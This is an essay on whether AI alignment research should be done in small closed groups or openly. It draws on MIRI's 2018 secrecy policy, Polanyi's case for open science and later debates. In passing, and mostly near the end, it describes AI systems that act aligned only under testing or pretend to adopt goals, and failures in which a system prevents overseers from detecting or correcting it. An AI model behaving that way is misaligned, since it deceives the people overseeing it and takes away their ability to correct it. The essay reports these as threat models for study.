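# Team size, openness and secrecy in technical discovery, and whether AI alignment research can be done in small closed groups

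## The question: how many people, how many groups, and who sees the results

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. For most of the field's short history, researchers followed the custom of computer science and posted their papers publicly. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced that it would keep most of its results private. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent group to do so. Alignment researchers still disagree about whether this is sensible. The disagreement is partly about AI and partly about the history of science, since people who favour secrecy often cite discoveries made by a few people working in isolation.

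Advocates of closed groups hold that a few able people can make the advances that matter, and that they should keep their results to themselves unless they decide to release them. Advocates of open work hold that progress needs many groups that publish their results promptly, so that anyone can read, check and build on them. Others propose that several groups share results with one another but not with the public.

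### Alignment, capabilities and the fear of publishing

Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, whatever people use them for. In principle, it is clearly distinct from alignment research. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how well it performs them, and alignment as the system's propensity to use those capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

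Researchers mean different things by alignment, and some of those meanings overlap with capability. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three. An aligned system may be one that reliably does the task its users set, one that does not worsen harmful social trends, or one that does not pursue its own goals against human interests and eventually escape human control. A change that makes a language model state fewer falsehoods is plainly an alignment result under the first meaning. But a researcher who worries about loss of control may object to it, because it makes the system more competent without making its goals safer. The case for secrecy comes largely from researchers with that worry.

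The label "safety" does not reliably identify safety work either. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of safety benchmarks, describes how capabilities work can pass as safety work because a safety team released it, a company wants good publicity, or an applicant hopes to please a grant-maker.

People fear publishing alignment results because of capability spillover, the help that those results give to capabilities research. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls this "capabilities externalities" and gives examples such as modelling what users prefer. A much larger example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it as an alignment technique, but it then helped turn language models into profitable chatbots, and the profits paid for more capabilities research. *On closed door AI safety research*,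 a post from 2025, treats the method's overall effect as an open dispute.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, offers a smaller case. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* traces how interpretability findings fed into Hungry Hungry Hippos, a new language model design. It predicts little effect on the overall pace of AI, but reports that the case increased its author's worry about publishing good interpretability work.

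The problem is hard because nobody can easily tell in advance which results will spill over. In *2018 Update Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, compared one possible outcome of alignment research to interval arithmetic, which puts guaranteed bounds on the rounding errors in a calculation but does not speed it up. A result like that is safe to spread. He compared another possible outcome to probability theory, which cannot sort photographs of cats by itself but was central to the discovery of the methods that can. MIRI's researchers could not tell which kind they were producing, and Soares took this as a reason for delay.

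*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* includes a rough method from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for weighing the danger that safety work speeds up capabilities. Let A be safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. Let B be how much they advance capabilities by accident, as a fraction of how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. Let C be the harm of bringing capabilities forward by a month, divided by the benefit of bringing safety research forward by a month. A month of safety work then brings capabilities forward by about A × B months, and it does net harm only if A × B × C is greater than 1. Christiano guessed 10% for B and between 1% and 10% for A. On those guesses, safety work does net harm only if C is greater than 100 (if A is 10%) to 1,000 (if A is 1%).

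That is reassuring about safety research as a whole, but less so about single results. The model uses averages, while Soares worries about the rare insight that turns out like probability theory, for which B could be well above 1. The model also compares doing the work with not doing it. Someone deciding whether to publish has a narrower question, which is how much of the spillover secrecy would prevent and how much safety progress would be lost.

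### Three quantities in one debate

People who argue about "small closed groups" tend to conflate three quantities. The first is team size, the number of people on a single project, which researchers usually measure by counting authors on a paper or inventors on a patent. The second is the number of independent projects on the same problem. The third is how widely and how soon the results are shared.

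The size of a group, the number of groups, and who sees the results can vary independently. Grigori Perelman worked alone and posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online for any mathematician to check. The wartime weapons laboratory at Los Alamos employed thousands of people in secret. Thousands of physicists work together at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, and they publish their results. After 2018, MIRI was a small team that mostly did not publish. Large projects can also have several groups working on the same question. Two of the collider's huge collaborations, ATLAS and CMS, searched for the Higgs boson with different detectors so that each could check the other.

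Or suppose a funder has fifty alignment researchers to organise. They could form one team of fifty or ten teams of five, and in either case they could publish everything or nothing. Evidence about the best team size helps the funder choose between fifty and five, but not decide whether the ten small teams should read one another's work, let alone whether the public should.

In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* (2019), James Evans, a sociologist and co-author of the best-known study of team size, urged funders to back many small, "largely disconnected efforts", as a venture capitalist would. This advice concerns the size and number of teams and doesn't require them to hide what they find. The works in the study were all public.

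Groups also differ in how widely they share results. Conjecture, a company that works on alignment, adopted a rule that staff must mark every internal project as secret, private or public. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure, under which researchers who withhold something must list what they withhold, justify it and state when they will reconsider. Some restrictions only delay publication. *On closed door AI safety research* recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report of a six-month embargo at Google DeepMind on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The post attributes most unpublished safety research at large AI companies to ordinary causes, such as the time it takes to write a paper, and says commercial advantage and public relations probably explain some of the rest. A group is closed if its results stay inside, whether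 or not anyone there fears spillover.

The three factors can still affect one another. If many groups are working on a problem, a group that hides its answer may gain little time before someone else finds it. Soares accepted, as a drawback of MIRI's policy, that the longer the institute withheld a result, the more likely others were to spend effort rediscovering it. If only one group were working on the problem, secrecy would hold back dangerous and useful results alike for longer.

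### From small teams to secrecy

The historical argument for closed alignment work has four steps, though its advocates rarely write all of them down:

1. Breakthroughs come from small teams.
2. Such teams can do without outside ideas and criticism.
3. Alignment is a problem of the kind that such teams solve.
4. Secrecy therefore protects more than it costs.

The claim that breakthroughs come from small teams has the most data behind it. Evans and two colleagues found that smaller teams produce more disruptive work, meaning work that later authors cite without also citing the earlier work it drew on. Even if this finding is entirely right, we can learn little from it about whether those teams could have managed alone. According to the University of Chicago account, small teams drew more than large ones on older and less popular publications, so they were still using other people's ideas.

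A defender of closed groups can fairly reply that a group that publishes nothing can still read everything others publish. But it loses outsiders who would spot its errors or build on its results in ways it had missed. Soares listed the loss of feedback from researchers elsewhere among the expected drawbacks. To show that small teams can do without this feedback, one would need to compare small teams that had outside critics with similar teams that lacked them, rather than look at team size alone. The defender's reply also weakens as more groups close, because there is less to read.

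Whether alignment research suits small closed groups depends on what one thinks the field is missing. MIRI's researchers thought it lacked clear concepts, and conceptual work may well suit a handful of people. A commenter on the 2023 post *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* instead pictured the solution to interpretability as a software package that thousands of users improve through complaints and small changes. Keeping the work closed might do little damage if the field needs one big insight, but it would do a lot of damage to a tool that improves through use.

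Navaie adds a reason to think that criticism matters more in alignment than elsewhere. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, but alignment researchers must show that a system will not do something, even when people try to make it fail. A team that relies on its own tests may miss the case that proves its ideas wrong. But in a pilot sample of ten published alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. With so small a sample, the true share could be as high as about 28%, and only one person coded the papers. Even so, advocates of openness cannot assume that outsiders will check a paper just because they can read it.

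Secrecy has to be judged separately from team size, by weighing the spillover it would prevent against the errors that would go uncorrected and the follow-on work that would never happen. The spillover prevented is small if capabilities researchers would have ignored the result or found it themselves within months. A reader who thinks so could accept everything about small teams and still want them to publish. Another commenter on the same 2023 post wanted researchers to "go dark" once they were getting somewhere and accept the loss of efficiency. For someone who thinks spillover could be catastrophic, secrecy may be worth it even if it slows the work badly. The history of discovery can help estimate how much secrecy slows the work, but not how dangerous the spillover would be.

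### What the evidence can show

Citation data are good for finding broad patterns because they cover millions of papers and patents across many fields. The team-size researchers could compare works from the same year and topic, and even works by the same author. But people choose their teams to suit their questions, and a large team may form because the question is already well understood and only the labour remains. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the team from the effect of the question using citations. Citations also measure how influential a work is, not whether it is right.

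A deeper problem is that failed projects seldom produce a paper. According to *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), apparent gaps in the literature are often places where doctoral students tried something, failed and moved on. Imagine that 100 small teams and 100 large ones each start a project. Twenty of the small teams publish a paper, and five of those papers open a new direction. Eighty of the large teams publish, and eight of their papers do so. The small teams have the higher success rate per published paper (25% against 10%), but the large teams have the higher rate per project started (8% against 5%). Nobody knows whether the real numbers look like this, because nobody has a full list of abandoned projects. The data also leave out results that closed groups never released.

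Natural experiments give better evidence about causes. An outside event changes the conditions for one set of researchers but not for a similar set, and economists compare what the two sets do next. For instance, a government might order some inventors to keep their patents secret while others in the same field publish as usual. But officials do not pick at random. If they restrict the most important inventions, which would have inspired the most follow-on work, a simple comparison will underestimate how much of that work secrecy prevented. The order may also bring money or staff, whose effects are hard to separate from those of secrecy. Even a clean result about wartime chemistry may not apply to AI alignment, because the chemists may never have had to consider whether a safety finding could advance a dangerous technology.

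Case histories can show how a discovery happened, which citation counts can't. They can also prove that something is possible, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens, because historians and advocates usually choose them after the success. Soares cites Archimedes, who intuited parts of calculus long before anyone formalised it, and Michael Faraday, whose intuitions about electricity and magnetism James Clerk Maxwell later turned into equations. Nobody keeps a matching list of isolated thinkers who failed. The Faraday case also gives less support to closed research than it seems to, because although few people were involved, Maxwell relied on reading what Faraday had written.

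Selection can also work against closed groups. Three employees of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, but the agency did not acknowledge this until 1997. By then the academics who rediscovered those ideas in the open had received the fame and the citations. There may be other successes that historians have never heard of. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios in 2018 that MIRI's decision was useful if only because it would generate data on what happens when a research group takes such a step. But one group is a small sample, and outsiders cannot judge the results it has kept to itself.

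## The case for small closed groups

Under MIRI's 2018 "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, staff would release a result only by an explicit decision, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Several people at MIRI wrote the announcement together, and Soares signed it. Most of its defence of secrecy is about speed rather than danger. Soares expected the policy to make MIRI's own research faster, apart from any effect of keeping results from others.

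### Deconfusion

MIRI aimed for what it called "deconfusion", which Soares described as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. A child wonders how eight plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Georg Cantor and others later worked out coherent concepts that ordinary students can now learn.

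Soares thought alignment was still at a muddled stage. Researchers talk about "aiming" a powerful AI system at a goal, but he admitted he could not say exactly what "aiming" meant. He used Faraday and Maxwell as his model of how a field gets past this stage. Faraday filled hundreds of pages with laboratory notes and diagrams, and Maxwell condensed the intuitions in them into a few equations that any physicist could use. MIRI's researchers saw themselves as still at Faraday's stage. If they ever reached a similarly concise theory, they meant to share it with the people building AI, so they never planned to keep everything secret permanently.

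### Long chains and small communities

Soares believed that clearing up these confusions was "a serial challenge", because some cannot be resolved until others have been. Adding researchers does little to speed up such work. He also thought history showed that such advances regularly come from small communities. Both claims are about speed. He supported the second, which is empirical, with a few cases he chose himself.

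He concluded from these claims that MIRI should not spend its time trying to influence the wider field. This is much less restrictive than secrecy, since a group can give up outreach and still post its notes online, much as Faraday published the experiments that Maxwell later read.

MIRI was trying to grow. Its new research involved building software, and Soares wrote that good engineers could now contribute, whereas previously only an unusual kind of mathematician could. MIRI's review of 2018 repeats the goal to "grow big and grow fast", with a target of ten new research staff by the end of 2019.

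Soares later made a better argument for small teams. He observed that strong alignment researchers do not "stack". Four times as many of them do not finish in a quarter of the time, because each new one tends to work in a different direction. Good collaborators and support staff might double the speed of one such researcher, but he had tried to get several of them to lead work in the same direction and failed. If every direction takes 30 years to produce results, a hundred researchers working in a hundred directions still need 30 years.

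He granted that real paths differ in length, so trying another path shortens the expected wait a little. But if nobody knows which path is shortest, that is a reason to have many small teams, not a reason for them to work in secret.

### The fear of having the wrong idea

MIRI's most unusual argument is that people who expect to publish think less freely. An alignment researcher knows that an insight might help capabilities research, but working out whether it would takes effort. So the researcher shies away from the idea before checking. Soares reported that he and his colleagues did this, and he feared that the ideas they were avoiding might include most of the deep ones they were looking for.

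As a remedy, MIRI held retreats and set aside rooms where everyone understood that nothing would leave without a tedious approval process and everyone's support. Researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely there. The 2018 policy extended this to the whole institute. Staff would now assess an idea's danger only before making it public, not before telling a colleague. MIRI had earlier been cautious even about logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that involved no practical engineering. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled the institute "paranoidly" checking that it was safe to release.

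This is an empirical claim about speed, even though the problem comes from a worry about protection. The evidence is thin, consisting only of reports from people who already shared the worry. It includes no comparison between closed retreats and open ones, and no count of how many of the freer ideas turned out to be good. A few days away from email might loosen anyone's thinking. Still, the effect is plausible, and David Manheim, who was not on MIRI's staff, recognised it from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing some defences in public for fear of giving ideas to attackers. He was commenting on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), which linked to the announcement from LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers.

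Even if the effect is large, a group may not need to keep most results secret to get it. Researchers need to know, while they are thinking, that nothing will be shared outside the group automatically. A group could promise that and still release most of its work after a review.

Soares added a related argument about attention, which he did not consider a major one. He wrote that early scientific work has often come from solitary or geographically isolated people. Perhaps they could develop a new way of seeing a problem because they did not have to keep translating it into everyone else's language. He compared this to startup founders who find it easier to focus while their company is in "stealth mode".

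Ben Pace, another commenter on Bensinger's post, supported this with the example of the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who worked alone from 1945 to 1948. Grothendieck said those years gave him a confidence that did not depend on consensus. He recalled that many of his contemporaries were quicker than he was but worked within a framework they never thought to change. Pace found MIRI's policy sensible for this reason, though he also called it a very bad strategy for building a field.

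Grothendieck's solitude protected him from other people's opinions but did not involve hiding results. In the 1960s he developed his geometry in a seminar near Paris with many collaborators, who wrote it up for others to read. A researcher can get most of the benefit of solitude by ignoring research fashions and declining invitations.

### Useless now, dangerous later

Soares also argued that outsiders would lose little from MIRI's silence. Machine learning researchers were not using logical induction or functional decision theory (MIRI's account of how an agent should make choices), and he did not expect them to. Readers of MIRI's papers often misunderstood why the institute cared about the results. Explaining half-formed ideas takes time that researchers could spend coming up with better ones. He conceded that silence would do more harm if many others were worried about the same confusions.

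This is another argument about speed, and it is in tension with the fear of spillover, because notebooks that nobody outside can use seem unlikely to speed up capabilities research. Soares's answer was that nobody can tell what will follow from an insight five or ten years later. But if a capabilities researcher might eventually make something of MIRI's notes, so might an alignment researcher, as Maxwell did with Faraday's work.

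Soares thought that MIRI should spread alignment results as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, a safeguard that speeds nothing up. He called the value of wide release "much less clear" for results like probability theory, which later helped people discover machine learning, but he did not call release harmful.

The two kinds of result can look alike at first. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat, who worked on games of chance in the 1650s, could not have foreseen that their work would contribute to software that recognises cats. But spillover can also be slow, and in this case it took about three centuries.

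Soares also pointed out that publishing is less dangerous if powerful AI is close, because developers who are about to succeed with existing methods have little use for a new theory of optimization. MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if powerful AI was very close. Deep learning has since advanced enormously without MIRI's concepts, so by his reasoning this argument for secrecy is weaker than it was in 2018.

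The last argument is that withholding a result keeps options open, because a group can publish it later but cannot take it back once it is published. Waiting also lets the group choose whether to share the result with the public, other closed safety groups or a single project it trusts. This asymmetry follows from logic alone, but how much it is worth is an empirical question. The option to publish loses value over time, because others have less time to build on the result before it is needed.

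### What MIRI expected to pay

Soares listed five costs:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers, and to judge them by working with them first.
- It would no longer speed up outside researchers by sharing insights as they came.
- It would get fewer ideas and less criticism from visitors and from researchers elsewhere.
- Donors would struggle to tell whether its work deserved support.
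- Keeping secrets would bring social costs and administrative work.

He called these drawbacks substantial. He said MIRI would work to offset some of the damage to recruiting, and he was not very worried about the loss to outsiders because he doubted they gained much from early results. He expected that MIRI would probably bear the rest in full. The same drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 it cared less about outreach and was less short of money, and he expected "a significant net speed-up". He did not estimate the gain or the loss, and said he was describing his beliefs, not trying to persuade every rational person to share them.

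Commenters on Bensinger's post pointed out that the list leaves some people out. One said that the people MIRI would recruit in five years were probably teaching themselves the subject from its papers. Another, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, did not want to spend it rediscovering what MIRI already knew.

MIRI published the first figures in its review of 2018. It had hired three researchers and now thought the most likely total by the end of 2019 was six to eight, short of its target of ten. Donations fell by 12%, to just over $5.1 million, and the number of new donors fell by 27%. These figures are consistent with the predicted drawbacks of the policy, but they are weak evidence because MIRI announced it only in late November, and donations in 2017 were unusually high because supporters had given cryptocurrency at the top of the market.

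The review provides clearer evidence of a cost that Soares had not listed, which is that outsiders lost one of the few ways they had to check whether the policy was producing the speed-up that justified it. Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's theoretical research, had publicly predicted how much progress it would make in several areas in 2018. When the predictions were scored, more of the work was private than he had expected. In one area he had predicted "modest" progress and the published work showed only "limited" progress, but MIRI warned that such scores were a poor guide to its progress overall. It made no new predictions for 2019 because it could not foresee what it would disclose.

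### The argument from sequential time

*A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022) gives a numerical example of the idea that alignment requires work that must be done in sequence. Suppose alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 researchers could finish that part in five years. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them.

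Four researchers could work on the four problems in parallel, but each problem would still take at least 25 years. Suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, is 26 years away. A project that completes all 900 years of the alignment work that can be done in parallel, but brings AGI two years closer, would make alignment come too late, because AGI would arrive in year 24 and alignment in year 25. For this reason, Soares rejected the common defence that research is good on balance if it helps alignment more than capabilities.

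In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (2024), Tamsin Leake argued that trusted researchers should share ideas privately and everyone else should post nothing. Her reasoning was that alignment researchers need to succeed before capabilities researchers do, however long that takes. She thought published ideas would tend to help capabilities more, because alignment is harder and so needs more steps done one after another, while capabilities research has far more people and money. Leake accepted that secrecy would make alignment research harder, but thought the result would still be better than the existing situation.

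Slowing both fields helps only if it delays capabilities research more than alignment research. In Soares's example, AGI arrives in year 24 if everyone publishes and in year 26 if alignment researchers keep quiet. If alignment still takes 25 years, keeping quiet means it is solved a year before AGI arrives. If the loss of outside criticism and help stretches it to 27 years, alignment still comes too late. Leake's argument therefore depends on secrecy delaying alignment less than capabilities, and neither she nor Soares measured these delays.

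The serial picture gives some reason to believe the claim, because if a few minds must work through a problem in order, a crowd of readers cannot speed them up much. But Soares also thought that the hardest conceptual work might need a new generation who learned a half-finished theory and were young enough to see past it, and they could not do this without being able to read the theory. When one person finishes a step and a stranger would take the next, as Maxwell did after Faraday, secrecy either stops the stranger from continuing or makes them repeat the first step.

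The model's numbers are invented, as Soares said, and commenters on *a note about differential technological development* questioned the model's structure. One asked whether building AGI also has a serial part. If it does, alignment work that spills over only into the parallel part of capabilities research will not bring AGI much closer. Another thought that practical alignment methods, without a full theory, might be good enough for each generation of AI, and that aligned systems could then help align the next. If so, alignment may not need the 25 years that the model assumes.

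People who replied to Leake disputed the protective benefit of secrecy. One argued that ideas that greatly help capabilities are hard to come by, and that researchers ignore most untested ideas anyway because there are too many. They value evidence that an idea works. If that is right, early conceptual notes are fairly safe to publish, and successful experiments are dangerous to release. Soares's note makes a related distinction. Someone else will probably think of an idea close to the mainstream within months or years, so hiding it gains little time. An odd idea is less likely to speed up AI at all, but it could speed it up a lot because nobody else was about to find it, so secrecy has the most to offer for odd ideas.

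Another reply contradicted MIRI directly, arguing that good people cannot do their best thinking under paranoid secrecy. Both accounts could be accurate, since a researcher may worry less in a closed group of trusted colleagues but more with nobody to talk to. Leake admitted that no infrastructure for private sharing existed and advised researchers to keep their ideas to themselves in the meantime, which would isolate them much more than the arrangement MIRI had praised.

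### Defences from 2025 and 2026

The best-funded example of insulated research is now Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, founded with two colleagues in June 2024. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies selling products have to join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs on them, and that there is merit in avoiding it, concentrating on research and coming out only when ready. Like Soares's remark about stealth mode, this is a claim about focus, but it concerns protection from market pressure more than from readers.

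Sutskever also argued that small groups can still matter, because past breakthroughs used few processors. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom, ran on two graphics processors. No experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. Patel answered, and Sutskever agreed, that the transformer did not become famous at once but gained acceptance as people built on it and tested it with more and more computing power. They could do this because its inventors had published it, so the example supports small teams much more than closed ones.

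He defended insulation, but with reservations. He said that people find it hard to imagine powerful AI until they see it, and that over the previous year he had come to put more weight on releasing it early and in stages. He added that this might change SSI's plans.

SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that by July 2026 SSI had raised more than $7 billion without releasing any notable models or research papers. The chipmaker Nvidia invested after SSI gave it rare access to the secret research, and said SSI had reached significant milestones. So a closed group can raise money despite the funding disadvantage that Soares conceded, at least if its founder is famous and investors can see the research. But SSI's fundraising is poor evidence that closed alignment research makes progress. Nvidia also supplies SSI's computing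 power, and its endorsement is no substitute for independent scientific review. SSI's secrecy may also protect a commercial lead, because the company is trying to build superintelligence as well as make it safe.

The 2025 post *On closed door AI safety research* argues mostly for openness but offers a narrower defence of secrecy. It supports withholding safety results that could improve other companies' models, and working methods for breaking the safeguards of models already in use. It also allows a short delay for further study of preliminary findings that might cause a false alarm. It adds a reason absent from MIRI's 2018 case, which is that models trained on public text may become more likely to deceive people if that text contains many claims that AIs do so. The author doubted that this risk always outweighs the benefits of publishing. All four reasons are about preventing harm, and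 each applies only to particular results, so a group could act on all of them and still publish most of its work.

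## The case for many groups working in the open

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, made the classic argument for open research in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He argued that thousands of scientists who each choose their own problems can work together without a planner because they read one another's published results and adjust what they do next.

To show how much this adjustment matters, he imagined people working separately, without it. People shelling peas together would shell just as many in separate rooms, and the members of a chess team would win just as many games. Scientists in separate rooms would continue for a while with the problems they already knew about, but science would stop when those ran out, because worthwhile new problems come from other people's results.

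### The jigsaw puzzle

Polanyi's main example is a giant jigsaw puzzle that someone needs finished as quickly as possible. If the organiser divides the pieces equally among hired helpers who each work alone, each helper gets almost nowhere, because few of the pieces in any one pile fit together.

Giving every helper a full set of pieces works slightly better. But the helpers all spend time on the same easy parts, and one who gets stuck cannot see that someone in the next room has already got past that point. He thought such a team would do little better than its best member working alone.

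The organiser does far better by putting everyone around one board. Whenever someone fits a piece, the others look for another that now fits. Each helper can watch one stretch of the edge and keep a few pieces in mind, so whoever is best placed to take the next step tends to take it. A supervisor cannot replace this shared view, because helpers who wait for instructions can achieve only what the supervisor notices.

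A closed group can read other people's work while keeping its own results secret. If only one group in a hundred does this, the field slows only a little, but nobody else can build on that group's results.

If alignment's confusions must be cleared up in order, as Soares believed, only one is ready to be worked on at a time, and most researchers have to wait. Working in the open still lets whoever is best suited take each step, whereas a closed group must rely on its existing members for every step.

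Spillover is a more serious problem for the analogy. Everyone working on Polanyi's puzzle wants to complete the same picture. In AI, some of the people who see open research are using it to pursue a different goal, and alignment researchers may not want them to reach it first.

Polanyi knew how hard it is to foresee what a discovery will lead to. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC programme, where someone asked them about technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of any, and the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Polanyi concluded that nobody can steer science towards useful ends: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." Soares also argued from this unpredictability, but concluded that researchers should wait before they publish.

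If Polanyi was right, a policy of holding back capabilities while alignment advances may not work. But his evidence came mainly from failed attempts to plan British university research in the 1940s, and those planners were trying to choose topics, not withhold results. He also explicitly excluded industrial and government laboratories, and companies now do most of the work on the most powerful AI systems.

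Polanyi's jigsaw argument requires that everyone who could contribute can see the progress so far. If an organiser could identify these people in advance, it might be enough to share the work with a few hundred of them. Polanyi doubted that anyone could do this, since nobody knows what the final result will look like or who will spot the next step. His argument therefore favours publishing to everyone, but it is weaker in a small field where most likely contributors already know one another.

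Polanyi also argued that results need a wide readership to find competent judges. No scientist understands more than a small part of science, but each can judge work in neighbouring fields, and chains of these overlapping judgments keep standards roughly equal everywhere. A group of five can judge only what its members understand. Polanyi admitted that collective judgment sometimes suppresses original work for a time, and noted that Max Planck's quantum theory took eleven years to gain final acceptance. Grothendieck escaped this pressure by working alone, but Planck's colleagues could accept his theory only because he had published it.

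### Publishing partial solutions

In 2021 Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, made a similar argument about AI. She was commenting on a discussion of how to make AGI go well, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had emphasised secrecy. Kosoy argued that a group that does not publish partial solutions is betting everything on producing a complete one by itself, without collaborators or outside critics. She could imagine this making sense for a project that had gathered the best minds on the planet, on the model of the Manhattan Project, but no AI safety organisation was anywhere near that.

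A made-up example shows how much sharing solutions could matter. Suppose a solution to alignment has four parts, and each of four groups has an even chance of solving any given part. A group working alone has about a 6% chance of solving all four, and the chance that at least one group does so is about 23%. If the groups share their solutions, each part needs only one group to solve it, and the chance of a complete solution rises to about 77%. The advantage shrinks if the groups tend to fail on the same part.

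These four groups need to see only one another's work, but Kosoy also wanted a larger audience. She wanted as many people as possible to work on the theory, and she wanted AI developers to know about it so that they would be more likely to use it. Telling developers can wait until the theory is ready, but new researchers learn the subject from published papers, so attracting them requires publishing before then.

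Kosoy also saw little danger in publishing much of this work, because it concerns idealised AI systems with far more computing power than anyone could build, and alignment had no complete solution even in that setting. Another commenter replied that alignment and capability are harder to separate than this suggests. For instance, any general improvement in prediction helps a system that must predict which plans people will approve of. Kosoy answered that if the two always advance together, secrecy makes sense only for a group that intends to build powerful AI by itself.

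That answer works only if every result helps capabilities equally. If some help much more than others, a group can reasonably publish the safer ones and hold back the rest.

Her critics' better objection was that people might mistake a partial solution for a complete one. Suppose a researcher finds a way to specify exactly the right goal for an AI system, but not a way to stop the system from merely pretending to adopt it. A company might decide the problem was solved and build the system. Kosoy replied that the researcher could describe the flaw in the same paper, and that companies would probably build powerful AI whether or not they had a solution. The objector pointed out that a warning does little good if readers don't believe the flaw is real.

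The objector proposed showing such work to perhaps five or twenty people at first. Neither of them defended keeping real progress entirely secret. Kosoy accepted that secrecy might become valuable near the end, when one group could plausibly finish the job.

Partial results can also add up to something dangerous. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter imagined alignment researchers publishing one harmless-looking result after another, then realising that the next one would greatly advance capabilities. They could withhold it, but 95% of what a rival needed would already be public. The researcher debating the commenter guessed that publishing 95% of the ideas would cut the time until someone else finished by only about 10%. The researcher argued that an incomplete software library attracts few users, and that people who need one often start again from scratch.

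The 10% is a guess, and it conflicts with the best reason for publishing partial solutions. If capabilities researchers rarely pick up unfinished work, alignment researchers may rarely do so either. Advocates of openness need a reason to think alignment researchers would use it more, perhaps because they already know which missing parts to look for.

### Independent teams and shared blind spots

Having many groups may also help catch errors. A commenter on Bensinger's 2018 post about MIRI's new policy compared having several alignment teams to a practice they attributed to NASA, in which three teams separately write a program to the same specification. The system runs all three versions and follows the majority when they disagree. Each version may have bugs, but all three are unlikely to have one in the same place. Similarly, several alignment teams are unlikely to overlook the same fatal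 flaw.

This depends on the teams making different mistakes. Suppose each of three teams has a 20% chance of missing a flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. Now suppose each team still misses 20% of flaws, but a shared mistaken assumption hides 10% of flaws from all of them. Even if their other mistakes are independent, all three will miss about 10% of flaws, and adding forty more teams with the same assumption would barely help.

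In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than if their errors had been independent. Some inputs were harder to handle, and different programmers made mistakes on them.

Alignment teams are even more likely to make the same mistakes, because many of them read the same papers, test their ideas on the same few models and depend on the same funders. For example, if they all judge a method by whether a model behaves well in tests, they could all wrongly approve a method whose models behave well only during tests. Ten teams with different methods and assumptions would protect against such mistakes better than a hundred teams with the same training.

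A majority vote is also unlikely to work in alignment. A computer can compare three versions of a flight program because they are supposed to produce the same output. Alignment teams often disagree about what they should build, so people have to compare the approaches and choose among them or combine their strengths. The commenter conceded that this works best if researchers can set aside their egos and their preference for their own inventions.

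The redundancy argument supports having many groups but does not require them to publish work in progress. Temporary secrecy may even help, since teams that read one another's drafts can pick up one another's assumptions. For example, NASA would gain little from having three versions of a program if the programmers had copied from each other.

Redundant teams are like the jigsaw helpers who each have a full set of pieces. This is a good way to check whether a finished section is right, though Polanyi thought it a poor way to finish a puzzle. For the check to work, someone must eventually compare all the teams' results. A small panel of reviewers could do this, but a group that never shows its work to outsiders cannot serve as a check on the others.

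### Training AGI in secret

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo worried about secrecy inside AI companies. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who led the writing of AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. He guessed that companies were announcing their most advanced capabilities three to nine months after achieving them. He expected the delay to grow once a company had AGI, because its leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and government intervention. Meanwhile, the company would use the AGI to automate its research and build even more powerful systems.

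Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the newest systems were aligned, and a similarly small number of executives and government officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought this especially dangerous because some alignment failures lead a system to prevent people from noticing or fixing them. People can learn from an ordinary failure and try again, but one failure of this kind could be catastrophic if the system is more capable than its overseers. He thought the most likely result was a misaligned system that its developers believed was aligned.

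He also feared that if they succeeded, a few people would control a system that could help them take over the US government, and that even well-meaning people might be tempted to misuse it.

Kokotajlo had previously opposed openness because he thought that announcing progress would make rivals race harder, and that whoever cut corners on safety would win. By 2025 he believed that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out what American companies were doing. He noted that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He had also hoped to prevent a seizure of power by making sure that good people reached AGI first, but he no longer trusted that plan.

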